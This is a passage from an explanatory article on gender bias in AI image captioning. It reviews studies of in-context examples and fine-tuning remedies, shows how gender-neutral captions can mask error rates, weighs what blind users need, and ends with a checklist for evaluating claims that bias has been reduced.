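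The effect on captions was much smaller. Xiang and colleagues asked for one-sentence captions of 2,130 photographs from MS-COCO, each showing one person. Phi-3.5 had a gap of −0.1 points without examples, −1.9 after eight examples showing only men and +2.1 after eight showing only women. When the models answered questions such as whether someone was sitting or standing, the examples' gender made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the examples' gender matters only when the answer contains gendered language. That fits their results, though they did not check the rest of each caption for stereotypes about clothes or character.

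Some systems automatically choose the stored pictures most similar to the new one as examples. In this experiment, the stored pictures showed twice as many men as women, and Phi-3.5 had a gap of about −2.3 points with the automatic methods, slightly larger than when every example showed a man. Using a balanced collection helped only partly, because the pictures most similar to a new one may still all show men. Two standard measures of caption quality were not useful for detecting these shifts.

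The researchers proposed keeping the example captions but replacing the photographs with images generated from those captions. They tested this on four models, using examples that showed only one gender. Among captions that stated a gender, the gap shrank in 24 of 32 comparisons, grew in six and stayed the same in two. The largest improvement was 0.9 points, for Phi-3.5, whose gap had been 2.5. Most of the gap remained, probably because the captions were still all about women. Choosing examples of both genders is easier, and it reduced the gap more for Phi-3.5.

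### Changing the model

Someone with a model's parameters can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. For this, Girrbach and colleagues used a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

The loss is zero when the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, whoever is in the picture. The researchers tried full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the main layers of the language model, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters that developers can switch on or off. They also tried prompt tuning, which uses the same loss to learn 20 vectors placed at the start of every prompt, and pruning, which removes parts of the network that are important for the biased answers but matter little for general performance.

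The table shows averages for five models. To check whether the remedies worked beyond the training questions, the researchers tested them on traits, skills and occupations left out of training. The last two columns show the relative change in scores on two general tests of image understanding.

| Remedy | Traits with a significant gap | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
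| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | | |
| Instructions in the prompt | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% |
| LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% |
| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% |
| Pruning 50% | 42% | 28% | 31% | −92% | −51% |

Prompt tuning removed the most bias, but the model lost more than half of its score on general tests. It may treat women and men alike because it no longer makes much use of the picture. Pruning lowered general performance by a similar amount and removed less bias. The researchers recommend full fine-tuning for a large reduction in bias and LoRA for a more cautious one, which fits the results in the table.

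The effect of fine-tuning varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In InternVL2-8B, fine-tuning halved the bias for traits and nearly eliminated it for skills and occupations. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased of the five models at the start, both kinds of fine-tuning increased bias. Anyone using this remedy would have to test their own model afterwards.

The loss is also lowest when a model answers "yes" half of the time, "no" half of the time, and never "unsure", even though "unsure" is the best answer. The researchers chose this loss because the models initially gave "unsure" so little probability. In their published examples, the trained models divided the probability roughly evenly among all three answers. A model trained in a similar way to describe photographs might treat women and men equally but still guess, writing "doctor" for half of the people in scrubs and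 "nurse" for the other half, regardless of gender.

*See, Don't Assume* (2025) is a popular summary of this research from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where several of the researchers work. It makes the remedy sound better than it was. The article reports that the changes nearly eliminate bias for skills and jobs, which was true of InternVL2-8B but not of the average across models. It also reports no significant drop in general performance, although full fine-tuning lowered the MMBench score by 24%. It describes the training loss as encouraging answers like "unsure".

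### How neutral captions can hide errors

Xiang and colleagues count a caption as an error if it states the wrong gender or mentions both genders. A caption that states no gender counts as correct. This is reasonable for a single caption, since "a person on a bicycle" isn't wrong. But it means that a model can lower its error rate just by writing "person" more often:

error rate = reveal rate × error rate among captions that state a gender

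Suppose a tester has photographs of 100 women and 100 men, and compares a chatbot with two supposedly improved versions. These numbers are invented:

| | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women whose gender it states | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Of these, wrong | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Men whose gender it states | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Of these, wrong | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total error rate | 8% | 4% | 3.5% |
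| Error gap (men − women) | −8 points | −4 points | +1 point |

Neither version A nor version B is better at recognising gender than the original, although A has half the original's error rate and half its gap, and B seems to have almost no bias. When they state a gender, all three versions are wrong about 12% of women and 4% of men. Version B also introduces a new difference, because it states a gender for every man but writes "person" for three quarters of the women. A tester can see this only from the reveal rates, which are 25% for women and 100% for men.

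Something similar happens with real models. Without examples, Phi-3.5 made one error in the 2,130 captions (0.05%), but only 21% of them stated a gender. After eight examples with generated pictures of men only, 85% of captions stated a gender and the error rate was 1.1%, more than 20 times as high. Among captions that stated a gender, the rate rose only about sixfold, from 0.2% to 1.3%, and the lower figure depends on a single error. The model probably stated a gender more often because all of the example captions contained a gender word. The reverse happened in 2018, when the Equalizer captioning system reduced its errors about women partly by writing "person" more often.

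Xiang and colleagues' generated pictures lowered the reveal rate of most models, so they recalculated the gap using only captions that stated a gender. This is much better than using all captions, but the captions from the two versions of a model may cover different photographs. If a model starts writing "person" for blurred figures, its remaining captions will cover easier pictures, and its error rate will fall even if it reads faces no better than before. A tester can avoid this by comparing the two versions only on photographs where both state a gender.

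Reveal rates should also be reported separately for women and men. Without examples, Idefics3 stated a gender for 82% of the women and 65% of the men, and Qwen3-VL did so for 83% and 72%. In the Spanish fashion test, however, Copilot left gender out more often for women than for men. Whether women or men are more often called "person" evidently depends on the model, and perhaps on the photographs.

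Word lists can cause errors of their own. The list in this study treats "waiter" and "actor" as masculine, so a caption that correctly calls a woman an actor would count as misgendering her.

### Whether descriptions should leave gender out

A chatbot can avoid misgendering people by never stating their gender. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) studied visually impaired users of Be My AI, the AI describer from Be My Eyes, and three participants reported that it had got someone's gender wrong. A user who can't see the picture may repeat the mistake to the person described. A description may also get someone's gender wrong even if every sighted observer would accept it. When a figure is masked or facing away, "person" is the accurate word.

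But blind users often want to know. Participants in the same study valued detailed descriptions of people, which in Be My AI's case included gender, approximate age, hair and sometimes ethnicity. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) reviews earlier research in which blind and low-vision people also wanted such details, though how much depended on the setting. On social networks, for example, they wanted to know people's gender, race and physical appearance. Sighted users can see these details, so leaving them out of a description gives blind users less information than everyone else in the conversation.

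In other research the paper reviews, blind and low-vision people thought it more appropriate to describe someone with concrete visual details than with identity categories. They made an exception for pictures where a person's gender, race or disability is central to the meaning. One Be My AI user similarly preferred "a woman with grey hair" to "an older woman".

Concrete details often suggest a gender even without a gender word, as Wan and colleagues found. They are still better than a bare guess, because they give the listener the evidence. But a chatbot that mentions hair only when describing women is still stereotyping, even if it leaves out the gender word.

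Users can also ask a follow-up question, but that is an imperfect substitute. Some models that described hidden workers neutrally answered "male" for most of them when they had to choose. A blind user who hears about "a person cutting hair" and asks whether it is a man or a woman may therefore still get a guess.

Another objection to neutral wording is that it can make women less visible. The best evidence comes from a study of written stories about talking animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm. The prompt gave no hint of the animal's gender. In 23,800 stories, the models used "it" or no pronoun for 57% of the animals, "he" for 41% and "she" for 2%.

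In an earlier survey, 1,327 people had continued nearly the same story, but only with the river as the setting. The fairest comparison therefore uses only the models' river stories:

| Animal's gender in river stories | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or not stated | 47% | 66% |
| Male | 40% | 32% |
| Female | 13% | 3% |

The models produced about a fifth fewer male characters than people did, but nearly four fifths fewer female ones. Finkley and colleagues argue that companies have nearly erased female characters by using neutral wording to reduce bias. This is a hypothesis about how the models were trained, which the companies keep private. Walsh told the University of Washington (2026) that researchers can only test the models from the outside.

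The differences between models give some reason to doubt that neutral wording is the main cause of the low share of female characters. OLMo 3, the most neutral model, avoided gender in 85% of its stories, but 22% of the characters it gave a gender were female, close to the 25% in the human survey. GPT-5.1 avoided gender in only 33% of its stories, and fewer than 3% of its gendered characters were female. If neutral wording were the main cause, OLMo 3 would be expected to have the lower share. A separate tendency to choose "he" seems to cause most of the harm, and neutral wording makes that tendency harder to notice.

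The survey gives more reason to worry about neutral descriptions than the models' stories do. Of the people who gave the animal a gender, three quarters made it male, though nothing in the text suggested one. If readers treat "a person repairing a bicycle" in the same way, many will picture a man when the photograph shows a woman. But generalizing from animals to people is a large step, and most respondents were readers of one data journalism website, so the proportion may be quite different for photographs.

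On balance, a chatbot that describes photographs for blind users should state perceived gender when the picture shows it clearly, use "person" when it does not, and apply the same standard to women and men. Users who prefer neutral descriptions should be able to ask for them. The case for neutral wording is stronger in a museum catalogue or a news archive, where a wrong word may stay online for years and the person pictured can't easily correct it.

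### Checking a claimed improvement

A tester can use this list to judge a claim that a chatbot now describes women and men more fairly:

- Find out what the test measured. Fewer biased answers to multiple-choice questions do not show that a model invents fewer dresses.
- Ask for the error rates for women and men separately, before and after the change. A total can stay the same while the errors move from one gender to the other.
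- Ask for the reveal rate for each gender, and the error rate among captions that state one.
- Check that both versions described the same photographs with the same prompt. Some of the photographs should be matched, because a model's answers can also depend on the background.
- Check that the model still mentions what is there. A chatbot that stops describing clothes will never invent a necklace, but it will be less useful.
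- Look for the same stereotype in another form, such as "possibly a doctor" for women and "a doctor" for men.
- Make sure that the test used garments, jobs and photographs that the developers did not use to make the change.
- Look at the size of the improvement in percentage points, and at how much it varied between runs. An improvement of half a point may not happen again.
- Look at the results for each model. An average can include one that got worse.
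- Compare any press release or blog post with the tables in the paper.
- Repeat the test on the version that people are using now, with the maker's current instructions in place.
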